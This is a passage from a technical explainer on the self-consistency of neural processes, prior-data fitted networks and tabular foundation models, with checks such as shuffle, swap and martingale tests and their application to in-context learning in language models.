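Even an ideal Gaussian neural process lacks context consistency when the true distribution isn't Gaussian. For the two thermometers, it would give each reading a mean of 15 and a variance of 26, with a covariance of 25 between them. If the first thermometer then reads 18, conditioning the joint Gaussian on that reading gives the second a mean of 15 + (25/26) × 3, or about 17.9. But a reading of 18 makes it almost certain that the heating works, so if the user adds the reading to the context and runs the network again,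 it gives the second thermometer a mean of 20.

### Chaining one-point forecasts

Autoregressive prediction can restore the dependence between targets. By the chain rule of probability,

p(y₁, y₂ | x₁, x₂, D) = p(y₁ | x₁, D) × p(y₂ | x₂, D ∪ {(x₁, y₁)})

If the forecasts on the right are exact, as with Laplace's rule for coins, their product is the exact joint forecast in either order. The one-point forecasts of an exact Bayesian therefore determine the dependence between targets.

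Bruinsma and colleagues applied this to trained CNPs without changing the networks or their training. Feeding sampled outcomes back in produces a joint sample, and feeding in the real outcomes gives their joint probability. The network doesn't need to be trained on chains because, as Bruinsma points out in the thesis *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*, a chain of m targets is the same as m separate one-target tasks with growing contexts, and the ideal CNP is the same for both.

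When the one-point forecasts are only approximate, the joint forecast depends on the order in which the points are sampled. Suppose an ideal CNP with Gaussian outputs forecasts the first thermometer, samples a reading, and uses it to forecast the second. The first forecast gives a 16 per cent probability to readings between 14 and 16, which almost never occur. But nearly any sampled reading is enough to tell whether the heating works. If it is 17, for example, the forecast for the second thermometer is centred on 20, with an error of about one degree. Over many samples, the second thermometer's readings therefore have two peaks, as they should, and fall between 14 and 16 less than 1 per cent of the time. If the order is reversed, the second thermometer gets the poor forecast instead.

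The ideal chained CNP is nevertheless at least as close to the exact joint forecast as the ideal Gaussian neural process, whatever the order. Bruinsma and colleagues proved this by writing the KL divergence from the exact joint forecast as a sum with one term per step of the chain. At each step, the ideal CNP outputs the best possible Gaussian for the exact one-point forecast, so the Gaussian implied by the joint Gaussian at that step can't be closer. The proof assumes ideal networks, so a trained CNP could still be further from the exact joint forecast than a trained Gaussian neural process.

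In principle, PFNs could gain even more from chaining. Their bins can represent both peaks at the first step, so an ideal PFN would recover the exact joint forecast, apart from rounding into bins.

### How much chaining gained

Bruinsma and colleagues compared convolutional networks on synthetic and real data. The chained networks predicted the targets in random order. The table gives average log loss per target, so lower is better. The last column shows the best result from a latent-variable or Gaussian neural process.

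| Task | ConvCNP, separate forecasts | ConvCNP, chained | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth curves | −2.38 | −3.60 | −3.51 (latent) |
| Mixture of four kinds of curve | 0.23 | −0.45 | −0.12 (latent) |
| Real hare and lynx numbers, forecasting | 4.70 | 4.27 | 4.28 (Gaussian) |
| Brain recordings, scattered gaps | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.35 (Gaussian) |
| Brain recordings, one long gap | 2.07 | 0.63 | 0.57 (Gaussian) |
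| Cloud cover over Antarctica | −0.58 | −0.88 | −0.62 (latent) |

Chaining improved the CNP in every row and usually made it at least as good as the best alternative. Training also took less compute. On the brain recordings, the chained network roughly matched the most flexible Gaussian neural process with fewer weights and much less training time.

Chaining improves the joint forecast by capturing dependence between targets, not by improving the forecast for each one. On curves drawn from a Gaussian process, where the exact joint forecast is known, the CNP's separate forecasts had a KL divergence from it of 0.41 per target. The exact Gaussian process with its correlations removed had a divergence of 0.40, so nearly all of the CNP's error came from treating the targets as independent. Chaining reduced the CNP's divergence to 0.01. In the cloud cover task, the average error of the point forecasts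 was 13.01 percentage points with or without chaining.

### Order and number of targets

Bruinsma and colleagues also drew curves from a chained ConvCNP at 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 points, once from left to right and once in random order. The order made little difference with 50 or 100 points. With 200 or more, the forecasts became biased, and random order performed better than left to right. The sampled points were by then at least about as dense as the training contexts, so the later steps of the chain used contexts unlike any the network had trained on. For a ConvCNP, this failure depends on the density of the points, while other CNPs tend to fail once the total number of points exceeds the number in training.

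On sawtooth curves, they measured how much the log loss varied across 100 random orders. When the chain started from an empty context, the spread was fairly large for the first few targets and shrank as the chain got longer. Starting from a modest number of real observations also reduced it considerably. This fits the thermometer example, where the Gaussian shape causes the most error at the first step. On data from a Gaussian process, where the correct one-point forecasts are Gaussian, the spread was close to zero.

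Bruinsma and colleagues recommend choosing a new random order for every sample. This spreads the early distortions over all the targets and stops the user's listing order from affecting the overall distribution of samples, but it doesn't restore full target consistency. The model gives the first thermometer a 16 per cent chance of reading between 14 and 16 when it predicts that thermometer alone, but about an 8 per cent chance when it predicts both thermometers in random order.

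To get a smooth curve at thousands of points without an overly long sampling chain, a user can sample outcomes at no more points than the network saw in training, then run the network once more with those samples as a new context. The network's mean forecast at any number of points then approximates a curve without measurement noise. Bruinsma and colleagues proved that, for continuous random functions, the mean of the exact forecast approaches such a curve as the number of sampled points grows.

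The main practical drawback is speed, since a chain needs one run of the network per target. Bruinsma and colleagues proposed, but did not test, sampling in blocks of K targets. This would divide the number of runs by K, but targets in the same block would again be independent.

### Forecasting all targets together

A *flow-matching neural process* is designed to capture dependence between target outcomes without a chain. It starts with random noise in place of every target outcome. A transformer takes the context and all the current target values, and outputs a direction and speed for each value. The user moves the values slightly as directed, runs the network again, and repeats this about 100 times until the noise has become a plausible set of outcomes.

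Hamad and Rosenbaum, who introduced the design, train the network on mixtures of true outcomes y and noise ε, ty + (1 − t)ε, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict y − ε, the direction from the noise to the true outcomes, by minimizing the squared error.

The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of targets, so this design is faster when there are many targets. *Flow Matching Neural Processes* compares it with a transformer neural process, a similar network trained to forecast targets one at a time. Sampling one curve at 200 points took 0.2 seconds with this design and 0.8 seconds with the transformer neural process. For an image of a handwritten character with about 750 unknown pixels, the times were 4.6 and 72.6 seconds. This design is slower at calculating the probability of known outcomes, because it again needs many runs, while the transformer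 neural process needs only one.

It was also more accurate on complicated data. On photographs of celebrities, its log loss was −6.37 per target, against −3.95 for the chained network, though the two were nearly equal on curves from Gaussian processes. The difference probably comes from the chained network's Gaussian steps. Hamad and Rosenbaum tested both on functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a random point, and the chained network blurred the jump while theirs kept it sharp.

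Each target's path depends on the current values of all the other targets, so adding an irrelevant target could change the forecast for the rest. Training discourages this because each example splits one function into random context and target sets, and the process that generated the functions satisfies both conditions. In the jump experiment, the forecast for a single point looked similar to what samples of the whole function implied. This is encouraging, but it is one visual comparison on a very simple problem.

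The chained transformer does not guarantee target consistency. Dropping the last target in the chain is harmless, but dropping an earlier one changes the context for those that follow. The main text of *Flow Matching Neural Processes* lists the transformer neural process among the designs that allow a target to be averaged out safely, but the appendix contradicts this. The appendix is correct about the chained version.

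A *neural diffusion process* also turns noise into outcomes for all the points together, but it learns only joint distributions with no context. To forecast from a context, the user divides one joint density by another:

p(targets | context) = p(targets and context) / p(context)

Context consistency then holds because moving a point from the targets to the context rearranges the same ratio. However, the ratios may not form a probability distribution. Suppose such a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to head-head and 0.2 to head-tail for two coin tosses, but 0.5 to heads for the first toss alone. After a first head, the ratios for the second toss are 0.8 for heads and 0.4 for tails, which add up to 1.2. The architecture doesn't guarantee target consistency, which would prevent this by making the probability of heads on the first toss 0.6.

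The model also has no direct way to sample outcomes given a context, so users need an extra method that steers the noise towards outcomes that fit it. The advantage is that the network doesn't have to learn how to use every possible context. Hamad and Rosenbaum trained a version of their own network this way, and its log loss was slightly lower than the usual version's, by 0.04 on both the curves and the handwritten characters.

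### BRUNO, which satisfies both conditions

A network that satisfies both conditions performs exact Bayesian inference, so one way to build it is to put an exact Bayesian model inside. Korshunova, Degrave and colleagues (2018), in *BRUNO*, did this for sequences of observations whose order doesn't matter, such as several images of the same character. The method has three parts:

1. An invertible neural network turns each observation into a code with the same number of dimensions. Running the network backwards recovers the observation.
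2. A simple statistical model forecasts the next code from the earlier ones, using an exact formula.
3. The network converts the forecast for the code back into a forecast for the observation.

In each dimension, the codes have some variance v, and any two of them have the same covariance ρ. The mean forecast for the next code, starting from m₁, changes after each new code zₙ as follows:

mₙ₊₁ = (1 − dₙ)mₙ + dₙzₙ, where dₙ = ρ / (v + ρ(n − 1))

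If v is 1, ρ is 0.5 and the first forecast is 0, the weights dₙ are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the first two codes are both 2, the forecast rises from 0 to 1 and then to 1.33. The last value is the average of the two codes and one imaginary earlier code of 0, much as Laplace's rule adds an imaginary head and tail. Korshunova and colleagues use a Student-t distribution instead of a Gaussian, so the forecast also becomes wider if the codes are more scattered than expected.

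The exactness carries over from codes to observations because the network transforms each observation separately. The density of an observation is the density of its code times a factor that depends only on that observation. In a joint density these factors multiply, so reordering the observations doesn't change the result, and conditioning on some of them cancels their factors. Even if BRUNO is poorly trained, its predictions are still exactly Bayesian, but under a bad prior.

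BRUNO also takes on the order of n steps to forecast from n observations, compared with n³ for a general Gaussian process, because each new code needs only a small update.

BRUNO is limited in the priors it allows. The dimensions of the code are independent of one another, and every pair of observations is equally correlated, so in effect BRUNO can infer only one location and one spread per dimension from a context set. Training determines which features of an image these numbers describe, which gives the model some flexibility. But the original version doesn't take an input, such as the time, with each observation, so it can't learn, for example, that neighbouring hours have more similar temperatures than distant ones. *Conditional BRUNO* (Korshunova et al., 2020) extended the model to observations with inputs.

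Bruinsma's thesis describes designing a neural network with context consistency as extremely difficult, with BRUNO a notable exception. Most designers have instead accepted networks that violate context consistency, so the size of the violation matters.

### Young's bound for CNPs

Young measures the violation by adding one point to the context of a CNP and seeing how far the forecast for another target moves. Write D for the original context, D⁺ for the context with an extra point (x*, y*), and x′ for the input of the other target. The *conditioning consistency gap* is

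Δ = KL( p(y′ | x′, D⁺) ‖ p(y′ | x′, D) )

Conditioning a CNP's joint forecast on y* never changes the forecast for y′, so any change at all counts as a violation.

The proof is short when the decoder is linear. Suppose the mean forecast is W(x′)ᵀr, where r is the average code of the n context points and W(x′) is a vector of weights for the target input. Suppose also that the forecast's variance σ² is constant.

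1. If the new point has code h*, the average code changes from r to (nr + h*)/(n + 1), a change of (h* − r)/(n + 1).
2. The mean forecast therefore moves by W(x′)ᵀ(h* − r)/(n + 1).
3. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². This gives

Δ = [W(x′)ᵀ(h* − r)]² / (2σ²(n + 1)²)

If every code has norm at most B and every weight vector has norm at most A, then h* − r has norm at most 2B, and the gap is at most 2A²B²/(σ²(n + 1)²). Doubling the length of a long context reduces this bound to about a quarter of its value.

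With A, B and σ all equal to 1, the limit is 0.5 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) for one context point, 0.056 for five and 0.0002 for a hundred. Young puts the gap at a hundred points on the order of 0.0001 nats and considers it unlikely to matter in most applications.

The gap also shrinks as 1/n² for other decoders if their outputs change smoothly with the code and their variance can't approach zero. This is because the code moves by an amount proportional to 1/n, and the KL divergence between two nearby Gaussians depends on the square of the difference between them. Young tested six nonlinear decoders with contexts of up to 300 points, and the gap shrank at almost exactly the predicted rate. For a decoder with infinite slope at the current code, the gap shrank only as 1/n.

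The rate can't be improved in general. For example, an encoder might give every positive outcome the code B and every negative outcome the code −B. If all the context outcomes are negative and the new one is positive, then h* − r is exactly 2B, and with a weight of A the gap equals the limit. A new observation that resembles the context produces a much smaller gap.

The proof relies on the CNP's plain average of codes. Young leaves networks that use attention, which include PFNs, to future work.

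### An exact Bayesian has a gap too

Young's formula measures the size of the network's own update without comparing it to the correct update, so it doesn't show whether the update is good or bad.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior who forecasts one toss at a time gives heads a probability of 8/12 after seven heads in ten tosses, and 9/13 after one more head. The KL divergence between these forecasts is about 0.0015 nats, so this Bayesian has a positive gap even though every forecast is exactly right for the prior. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, one more head produces a gap of about 0.00002 nats. The gap for exact Bayesian prediction therefore also shrinks roughly as 1/n².

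The halfway rule, which no prior can produce, does better on this measure. After seven heads in ten tosses, one more head moves its forecast from 0.6 to 0.614, a gap of 0.0004 nats, while a forecaster who always gives 0.5 has a gap of zero.

Young partly recognises this, writing that "a nonzero gap is what makes CNPs useful", since a gap of zero would mean that the network ignores new evidence. But Young also describes the gap as the distance between the CNP's update and any update a valid conditioning rule could produce. The coin example contradicts this, because moving from 8/12 to 9/13 is valid conditioning. The gap shows only that multiplying the one-toss forecasts together would give the wrong joint forecast, which is equally true of the Bayesian's one-toss forecasts.

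The martingale check distinguishes Laplace's rule, which passes, from the halfway rule, which fails, because it lets legitimate moves up and down cancel. Young's measure squares the moves, so those in opposite directions can't cancel.

Young's linear decoder fails the martingale check in a way that the gap doesn't isolate. An exact forecaster's variance falls on average with each new outcome, by an amount equal to the variance of the change in its mean. The linear decoder's variance is constant, so it can't have the martingale property unless its forecasts ignore the new outcome.

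Young's bound is still useful as an upper limit. The KL divergence from the average next forecast to the current one can't exceed the average gap, so if the gap is tiny for every possible outcome, the martingale violation over one step must also be tiny. This is reassuring when adding a single observation to a large context.

The bound is much less reassuring for someone who simulates hundreds of further observations. It lets the mean move by up to 2AB/(n + 1) at each step, and these moves can all go in the same direction. With A and B equal to 1, the permitted moves between 100 and 1,000 context points add up to about 4.6. The mean can only range from −1 to 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any drift that the network could produce over a simulation of that length.

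## Checking whether a trained model contradicts itself

Someone with a trained network can check it for contradictions, without knowing the true distribution or the training prior, by obtaining the same forecast by two routes and comparing the results. Both routes have to use the same information, because otherwise even exact Bayesian forecasts can differ. This requirement makes it harder to interpret a large 2026 study in which every network failed.

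### Three checks

Suppose a network predicts whether a patient has an infection, using a table of earlier patients as its context.

1. **Shuffle the context.** Put the earlier patients in several different orders and forecast the same new patient each time.
2. **Swap two new rows.** Forecast one new patient, add each possible outcome to the table in turn, and forecast another new patient. Multiplying the probabilities gives a joint forecast for the pair. Then repeat this starting with the other patient. With a yes-or-no outcome, the two joint forecasts take six runs of the network.
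3. **Average over a missing outcome.** Forecast one patient directly. Then fill in the other patient's outcome each possible way, forecast again, and average the results using the network's own probabilities for that outcome. Falck and colleagues apply a version of this check to language models.

| Check | What a failure shows | A bad rule that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | The forecast depends on the order of the data | Moving the observed frequency of heads halfway towards one half |
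| Swap | The joint forecast depends on the order the user chose | Letting the first toss fix all later forecasts |
| Average | The forecast drifts, on average, as the network simulates more data | Letting the first toss fix all later forecasts |

A forecaster who always gives 50 per cent passes all three checks, so accuracy needs to be reported alongside the results. The results also depend on which contexts the user tries, as the halfway rule showed. Small contexts deserve the most attention, since Young's bound allows a CNP the largest contradictions there.

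*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* found that, in synthetic tests, transformers built to pass the shuffle check did worse than transformers with ordinary *causal masking*, in which each context point can use only the points before it.

### Ruling out noise

Before comparing two routes, the user can run the same query twice. If the answers differ, the software is using random numbers, and the user should fix the random seed. If the network outputs class probabilities, the user can then add up all the possible outcomes exactly, without sampling, and any difference larger than rounding error is a real contradiction. For numerical outcomes, the user can pick a pair of values and compute their joint density in both orders, also without sampling.

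Simulation makes the comparison harder because a distance counts chance differences in either direction as positive, so they don't average out to zero. Suppose both routes give infection a probability of 0.5, but the user estimates each from 100 simulated patients. The estimates will differ by about 0.056 on average, even though there is no contradiction. Simulating the same route twice shows how large a difference to expect from chance.

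Squared differences have a similar bias. Suppose a network gives a patient a risk of 0.6, which will move to 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability once a test result arrives. The average is still 0.6, so there is no violation, but the squared difference for any simulated result is 0.04. *Martingale-Consistent Self-Supervised Learning* (Gögl, Xing and Yau, 2026) avoids this by simulating two results independently and multiplying the two differences. Here the product is 0.04 half the time and −0.04 the other half, so it averages to zero. In general, its average is the square of the true violation, though single products are noisy.

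### Six tabular models, seventeen data sets

Klötergens and colleagues applied the swap and averaging checks to columns in six tabular foundation models. They chose two columns, A and B, that plausibly depend on each other, and had each model predict both for the same row. The swap check tested factorization consistency, which means that the joint forecast is the same whichever column is predicted first. The averaging check tested marginalization consistency, which means that the forecast for A is the same whether it is made directly or by averaging over B.

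The proof that factorization consistency implies marginalization consistency takes three steps. Here p(a) and p(b) are the direct forecasts, and p(a | b) and p(b | a) are the forecasts when the other column is known.

1. Averaging over B gives Σ p(a | b) p(b), with the sum running over all values of b.
2. By factorization consistency, each term equals p(b | a) p(a).
3. Since p(a) does not depend on b, it comes out of the sum. The remaining probabilities p(b | a) add up to 1, which leaves p(a), the direct forecast.

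One of their examples uses a table of 6,497 wines with eleven measured properties, a quality rating and a colour. They deleted the colour column and had TabPFN-3 forecast the rating of one bottle. Then they restored the column, forecast the rating once as if the wine were red and once as if it were white, and averaged these two forecasts, weighted by TabPFN-3's own probabilities for the colour. The averaged forecast clearly differed from the first one. Over all the wines, the average total variation distance between the forecasts made with and without the colour column was only 0.021, but for the worst bottle it was 0.66, which means that the probability of some set of ratings differed by 0.66 between the two.

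The study tested TabPFN v2, TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and TabDPT on ten classification and seven regression data sets. It tested the original TabICL and Google's TabFM only on classification because they don't provide probabilistic regression. Every model violated both conditions on every data set it was tested on.

In classification, the average distances under marginalization consistency ranged from about 0.001 to 0.06. They were mostly larger under factorization consistency, reaching 0.17 for TabDPT on a car-ratings dataset. In regression, the distances were much larger, from 0.016 to 0.29 under marginalization and from 0.13 to 0.48 under factorization. The table shows some of the results for TabICLv2.

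| Data set | Columns predicted | Average distance, marginalization | Average distance, factorization | Worst row, factorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel coils | Annealing grade, steel grade | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.29 |
| Wine | Quality, colour | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.72 |
| Diamonds | Cut, colour | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.61 |
| Concrete | Strength, water content | 0.124 | 0.258 | 0.80 |
| Boston houses | Value, number of rooms | 0.285 | 0.476 | 0.90 |

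The Boston result is unusually bad. The other three regression models had average distances of only about 0.06 to 0.07 there under marginalization.

Numerical error can't explain these gaps. The classification results are exact sums. For regression, Klötergens and colleagues replaced the forecast for B with 1,000 equally likely values and compared the forecasts for A on a grid of 20 cells. A coarse grid can't create a difference between two distributions, though it can hide one. To measure the remaining error, they ran the same code on a Gaussian process that satisfies both conditions exactly. It scored at most 0.00045 under marginalization and 0.0015 under factorization, far below the smallest average for any network.

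More accurate models were not reliably more consistent. TabFM, which ranked highest of the six on the TabArena benchmark, was the most consistent classifier, but accuracy and consistency were not strongly linked within individual data sets. Klötergens and colleagues also found no clear link across single rows after removing those where the forecast was already almost certain. TabDPT was among the less consistent models under factorization, even though its training repeatedly swaps the roles of target and input columns, which might be expected to help it handle both orders.

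These contradictions matter to anyone with missing data. Someone who doesn't know a wine's colour can delete the colour column or average the model's forecasts over the possible colours, and the two methods may give different forecasts of the wine's rating.

### Wrong about the world, or without a prior?

The true distribution satisfies both conditions, so any failure shows that some of the forecasts are wrong. A bound proved by Klötergens and colleagues implies that the log loss of TabICLv2's joint forecasts for the Boston houses, averaged over the two orders, is at least 0.11 nats above the best possible. For the wine table, the same calculation gives a minimum excess of only 0.0002 nats.

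The failures may not rule out a prior that could produce the forecasts, because the usual consistency conditions keep the context fixed, while these checks change it by deleting a column from the whole table.

Klötergens and colleagues defend this choice in an appendix. Current tabular networks can't take a column that is present in the context but absent from the new row. Marking the new value as missing isn't the same as averaging over it, because a network may fill in a single value or treat the absence as evidence. They conclude that their conditions are the only form of marginalization consistency that applies to such a network's own forecasts, but acknowledge that these conditions are stricter than the usual ones. If the forecasts for each column given the other fit some joint distribution, a network can satisfy the conditions only if deleting one column's known values doesn't change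 the forecast for the other.

An exact Bayesian, who learns from the table, can fail this requirement. Suppose each row of the table records one toss of coin A and one toss of coin B. The two coins have the same probability of heads, either 0.2 or 0.8, and the Bayesian considers both values equally likely. The table has one row, in which A landed heads and B landed tails.

- **Direct route.** With column B deleted, the Bayesian knows only about one head. The value 0.8 now has probability 0.8, so the forecast for A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.
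- **Averaging route.** With column A deleted, the Bayesian knows only about one tail and gives B a probability of 0.32 of landing heads. With both columns restored, the forecast for A is 0.68 if B lands heads in the new row and 0.32 if it lands tails. The average is 0.32 × 0.68 + 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.435.

The two routes differ by 0.245, even though every forecast is exactly correct for the prior and the data supplied. If the Bayesian keeps both columns throughout, the head and the tail cancel and both routes give 0.5.

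The Gaussian process that Klötergens and colleagues used to measure numerical error also makes exact Bayesian predictions, and it passes the check. But they chose its covariance so that, given the known values in one column, the known values in the other don't help predict the rest of the first, and most priors lack this property.

Bayesian uncertainty is a weaker explanation for a gap when the table is longer. With ten rows and eight heads in each column, the gap in the coin example falls to about 0.00015, because either column alone leaves little uncertainty about the answer. The diamonds table has 53,940 rows, yet TabFM's two routes differed by 0.76 for one diamond. Approximation error in the network seems the more likely explanation for that difference. However, an unusual row can leave a Bayesian uncertain even with a long table, and a prior that fits the data badly may give different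 answers for different sets of columns, however long the table is.

The study is therefore strong evidence about distance from the truth and weaker evidence about distance from any prior. Klötergens and colleagues also say that their results do not refute the martingale property across rows, which *TabMGP* (2025) relies on to build a posterior from TabPFN's forecasts. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) does not rely on this property because it uses the network only for the first forecast.

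### When the new row is itself evidence

Keeping the same columns doesn't always make the comparison fair, because the inputs of a new row can be informative too. Suppose half of all clinics are in an epidemic. In those clinics, 80 per cent of patients cough and 80 per cent have a virus. In the others, both figures are 20 per cent. Within any one clinic, coughing and the virus are unrelated, but a new patient's cough still raises the probability of the virus because it suggests that the clinic is in an epidemic.

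Even an exact Bayesian can fail the swap check if the forecast for the first patient doesn't use the second patient's symptoms. Suppose Ann coughs and Bob doesn't, both attend the same clinic, and there is no earlier data. If the Bayesian starts with Ann, the probability that both have the virus is 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.46. If it starts with Bob, the probability is 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.22. If the Bayesian knows from the start that Ann coughs and Bob doesn't, both orders give 0.34.

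Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that this situation is common. A prior is *separable* if the distribution of the inputs and the rule linking inputs to outcomes are independent. They prove that even simple structural causal models can break this condition. Mixtures of different generators also break it, unless the generators share a prior over inputs or a prior over rules. They also trained a network on a small problem where they could calculate the exact answers. Its forecasts matched those of a Bayesian who treats the new row's inputs as evidence about the whole table.

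For typical new rows, the effect disappears as the context determines the underlying distribution more precisely, so a swap check is easier to interpret with a long context. The check is also safe when the inputs reveal nothing about the function, such as measurement times fixed in advance. In other cases, a network that accepts extra rows without outcomes could help. Kobialka and colleagues trained one such network, SemiTabICL. In principle, a user could give such a network both patients' inputs in every query, so that all the forecasts use the same information.

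### Order dependence in transformer neural processes

Some networks fail the shuffle check by design. In a standard transformer neural process, every context point can attend to every other, so the order doesn't matter, but each new observation requires reprocessing the whole context. *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (Mortimer, Diaconu et al., 2026) uses causal masking instead, so earlier calculations stay valid when data arrive. The work per new observation then grows in proportion to the length of the context instead of its square, but shuffling the context can change the forecast.

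To measure the damage, they compare a network's joint forecast q with q̂, the average of its joint forecasts over all orders. The *KL gap* is KL(q ‖ q̂), which is zero if the order has no effect. If the true distribution p is exchangeable, then

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q̂ ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ q̂)

so averaging over orders brings the forecast closer to the truth by exactly the KL gap. For example, after one head, the halfway rule gives head-tail a probability of 0.1875 and tail-head 0.125. Averaging replaces both with 0.156, and the KL gap is 0.0063 nats.

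Mortimer and colleagues tested networks on curves from Gaussian processes, starting with 20 context points and adding 40 more one at a time. They estimated q̂ from 256 random orders and averaged the results over 2,000 data sets. The causally masked networks had KL gaps similar to the standard network's, which ignores context order. An approximate Gaussian process method designed for streaming data had a larger gap. In a second test, which started with three context points and added 100, the masked network with the better training method had a gap only slightly larger than the standard network's.

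They conclude that most of the inconsistency comes from the lack of context consistency that both designs share, and little from the masking. However, their estimate of the gap is flawed. At each step they add the real outcome to the context, but they evaluate the resulting chain of forecasts on simulated outcomes that never entered it. The product of those forecasts is not the network's joint forecast, and it can change with the order of the outcomes even for an exact Bayesian. For example, Laplace's rule is exactly Bayesian, so its true gap is zero. After seven heads in ten tosses, with a head and a tail still to come, this method gives it a gap of about 0.0018 nats.

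Another of their measurements avoids this problem. Following Bruinsma and colleagues, they measured how much the joint log probability of the real outcomes varied across random target orders, which for an exact Gaussian process would be zero. The masked network with the better training method was about as sensitive to order as the standard one, and the other masked network was slightly more sensitive. This supports their conclusion that causal masking adds little inconsistency, at least on the problems they tried.

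The masked networks lost little accuracy. The better-trained masked network matched or beat the standard network on most tasks, including temperature forecasts and tables of real data.

### Training against contradictions

A builder can add a penalty for contradictions to the training loss. Gögl and colleagues do this for models that have to work with missing inputs. In their example, a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 0.30 from vital signs alone. If the average forecast after the laboratory results, given those vital signs, would be 0.45, the earlier forecast was too low. Their loss adds a multiple of the squared difference between the current forecast and the expected later one:

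total loss = prediction loss + λ × (current forecast − expected later forecast)²

Training still needs the prediction loss, because a model that always gives the same answer incurs no penalty. The method also needs a second network to simulate the missing inputs, and a poor simulator would push the forecasts towards the wrong average. Gögl and colleagues report that their models are more robust and better calibrated when inputs are missing, on time series, tables and images. Their models learn from one data set in the ordinary way, so these results don't show whether the penalty would help a PFN.

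*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) penalises a different contradiction, in networks that output a posterior over parameters. By Bayes' rule, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, must be the same for every parameter value, given the same data. For example, with a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, r, and one particular sequence of seven heads in ten tosses, the ratio is 1/1,320 whether r is 0.5 or 0.7. The training penalty is the variation in this ratio across parameter values. Builders can apply it to real data because it doesn't require the true parameters. But it requires a prior density and either a likelihood or a learned substitute for one, so it can't be used on a network whose prior nobody can write down.

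Klötergens and colleagues suggest penalising violations of their own conditions while pretraining tabular networks. This could make forecasts less dependent on arbitrary choices, but it could also make them less Bayesian. In the example with two coins, the exact forecasts are 0.68 by one route and 0.435 by the other, and the penalty would push them closer together. The exact forecasts already minimise the ordinary log loss, so adding a penalty that they incur moves the optimum away from them. A builder who wants to approximate a particular prior should penalise only contradictions between forecasts that use the same information.

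## Testing in-context learning in language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Nobody sorts that text into context sets and targets or chooses a prior over coins or functions. Yet when a user types in ten coin tosses, or a few worked examples of a task, the model continues the pattern with its weights unchanged. This is called *in-context learning*. If the continuations match Bayesian forecasts, the model must have acquired the implicit prior from the text.

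### Inferring a hidden concept

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suggest how in-context learning could arise. They assume that every training document follows a hidden concept, which determines what tends to come after what. A short biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer which concept the document follows. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", a model that infers the biography concept will continue with "Polish".

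In their mathematical version, each document starts with a random draw of a concept θ from a prior. The document then comes from a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a token at each step, with θ setting the probabilities of the changes. A network that has learned this distribution perfectly must complete a prompt according to

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

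This is a posterior predictive distribution with the concept as the unknown.

The difficulty is that prompts don't look like documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even under the right concept, θ*. Xie and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. For any other concept θ, divide the probability of the prompt under θ by its probability under θ*. With n examples, write this ratio as exp(n rₙ(θ)).
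2. Each example adds evidence for θ*, measured by the KL divergence between the two concepts' forecasts, summed over the example's tokens. The unnatural joins between examples add an error, but only a limited amount per example.
3. If the evidence exceeds the error for every wrong concept, rₙ(θ) settles below zero. The ratio then shrinks exponentially, and in the end only θ* contributes to the integral.

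Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins. A calculation that ignores the joins shows how quickly evidence can accumulate. Suppose the right concept starts with a probability of 1 per cent and gives each observed answer a probability of 0.9, while the alternatives give it 0.3. Each example then triples the odds of the right concept, so its probability reaches 71 per cent after five examples and 99.8 per cent after ten.

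The proof assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly and that the correct concept appears in training. It also assumes that, under that concept, any hidden state can follow any other, so no abrupt transition can rule the concept out. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) rightly points out that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

The conclusion is also narrower than the word "Bayesian" suggests. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's most likely answer becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, any forecast above one half meets that standard, because it makes heads the most likely answer. The halfway rule meets it too, although no prior produces that rule.

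The order of the examples can also matter under this account, which treats the whole prompt as one continuous document. When Xie and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic documents of this kind, the networks learned from examples in the prompt, but their accuracy depended on the order of the examples.

### Letting the model simulate the missing data

Falck and colleagues tested the stronger claim that, for data whose order carries no information, a language model's forecasts could come from one prior over the unknown quantity. If so, the forecasts must have the martingale property. Their drug trial, in which a model simulates the 50 patients still to come, suggests a way to check this. The simulated patients contain no new information, so on average they should not change the model's forecast. Falck and colleagues call a systematic change an "introspective hallucination".

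In the experiments, a model continues a list of n observations with m simulated ones, produced one at a time. After many such runs, Falck and colleagues compute three statistics:

- **Drift.** Take the average of the first half of each run minus the average of the second half, and average this over the runs. Without drift it should be close to zero.
- **Correlation.** With heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, average (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ)zᵢ over the runs. This compares how a toss goes together with the next one and with one k places later. Suppose a model produces heads half the time but repeats its previous toss with probability 0.6. It has no drift, but two neighbouring tosses are both heads 30 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for tosses far apart.
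- **Spread.** Compute the frequency of heads in each run, and take the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. This reflects how unsure the model is about the coin. If the runs lengthen in step with the data, a Bayesian's spread halves when the data quadruple.

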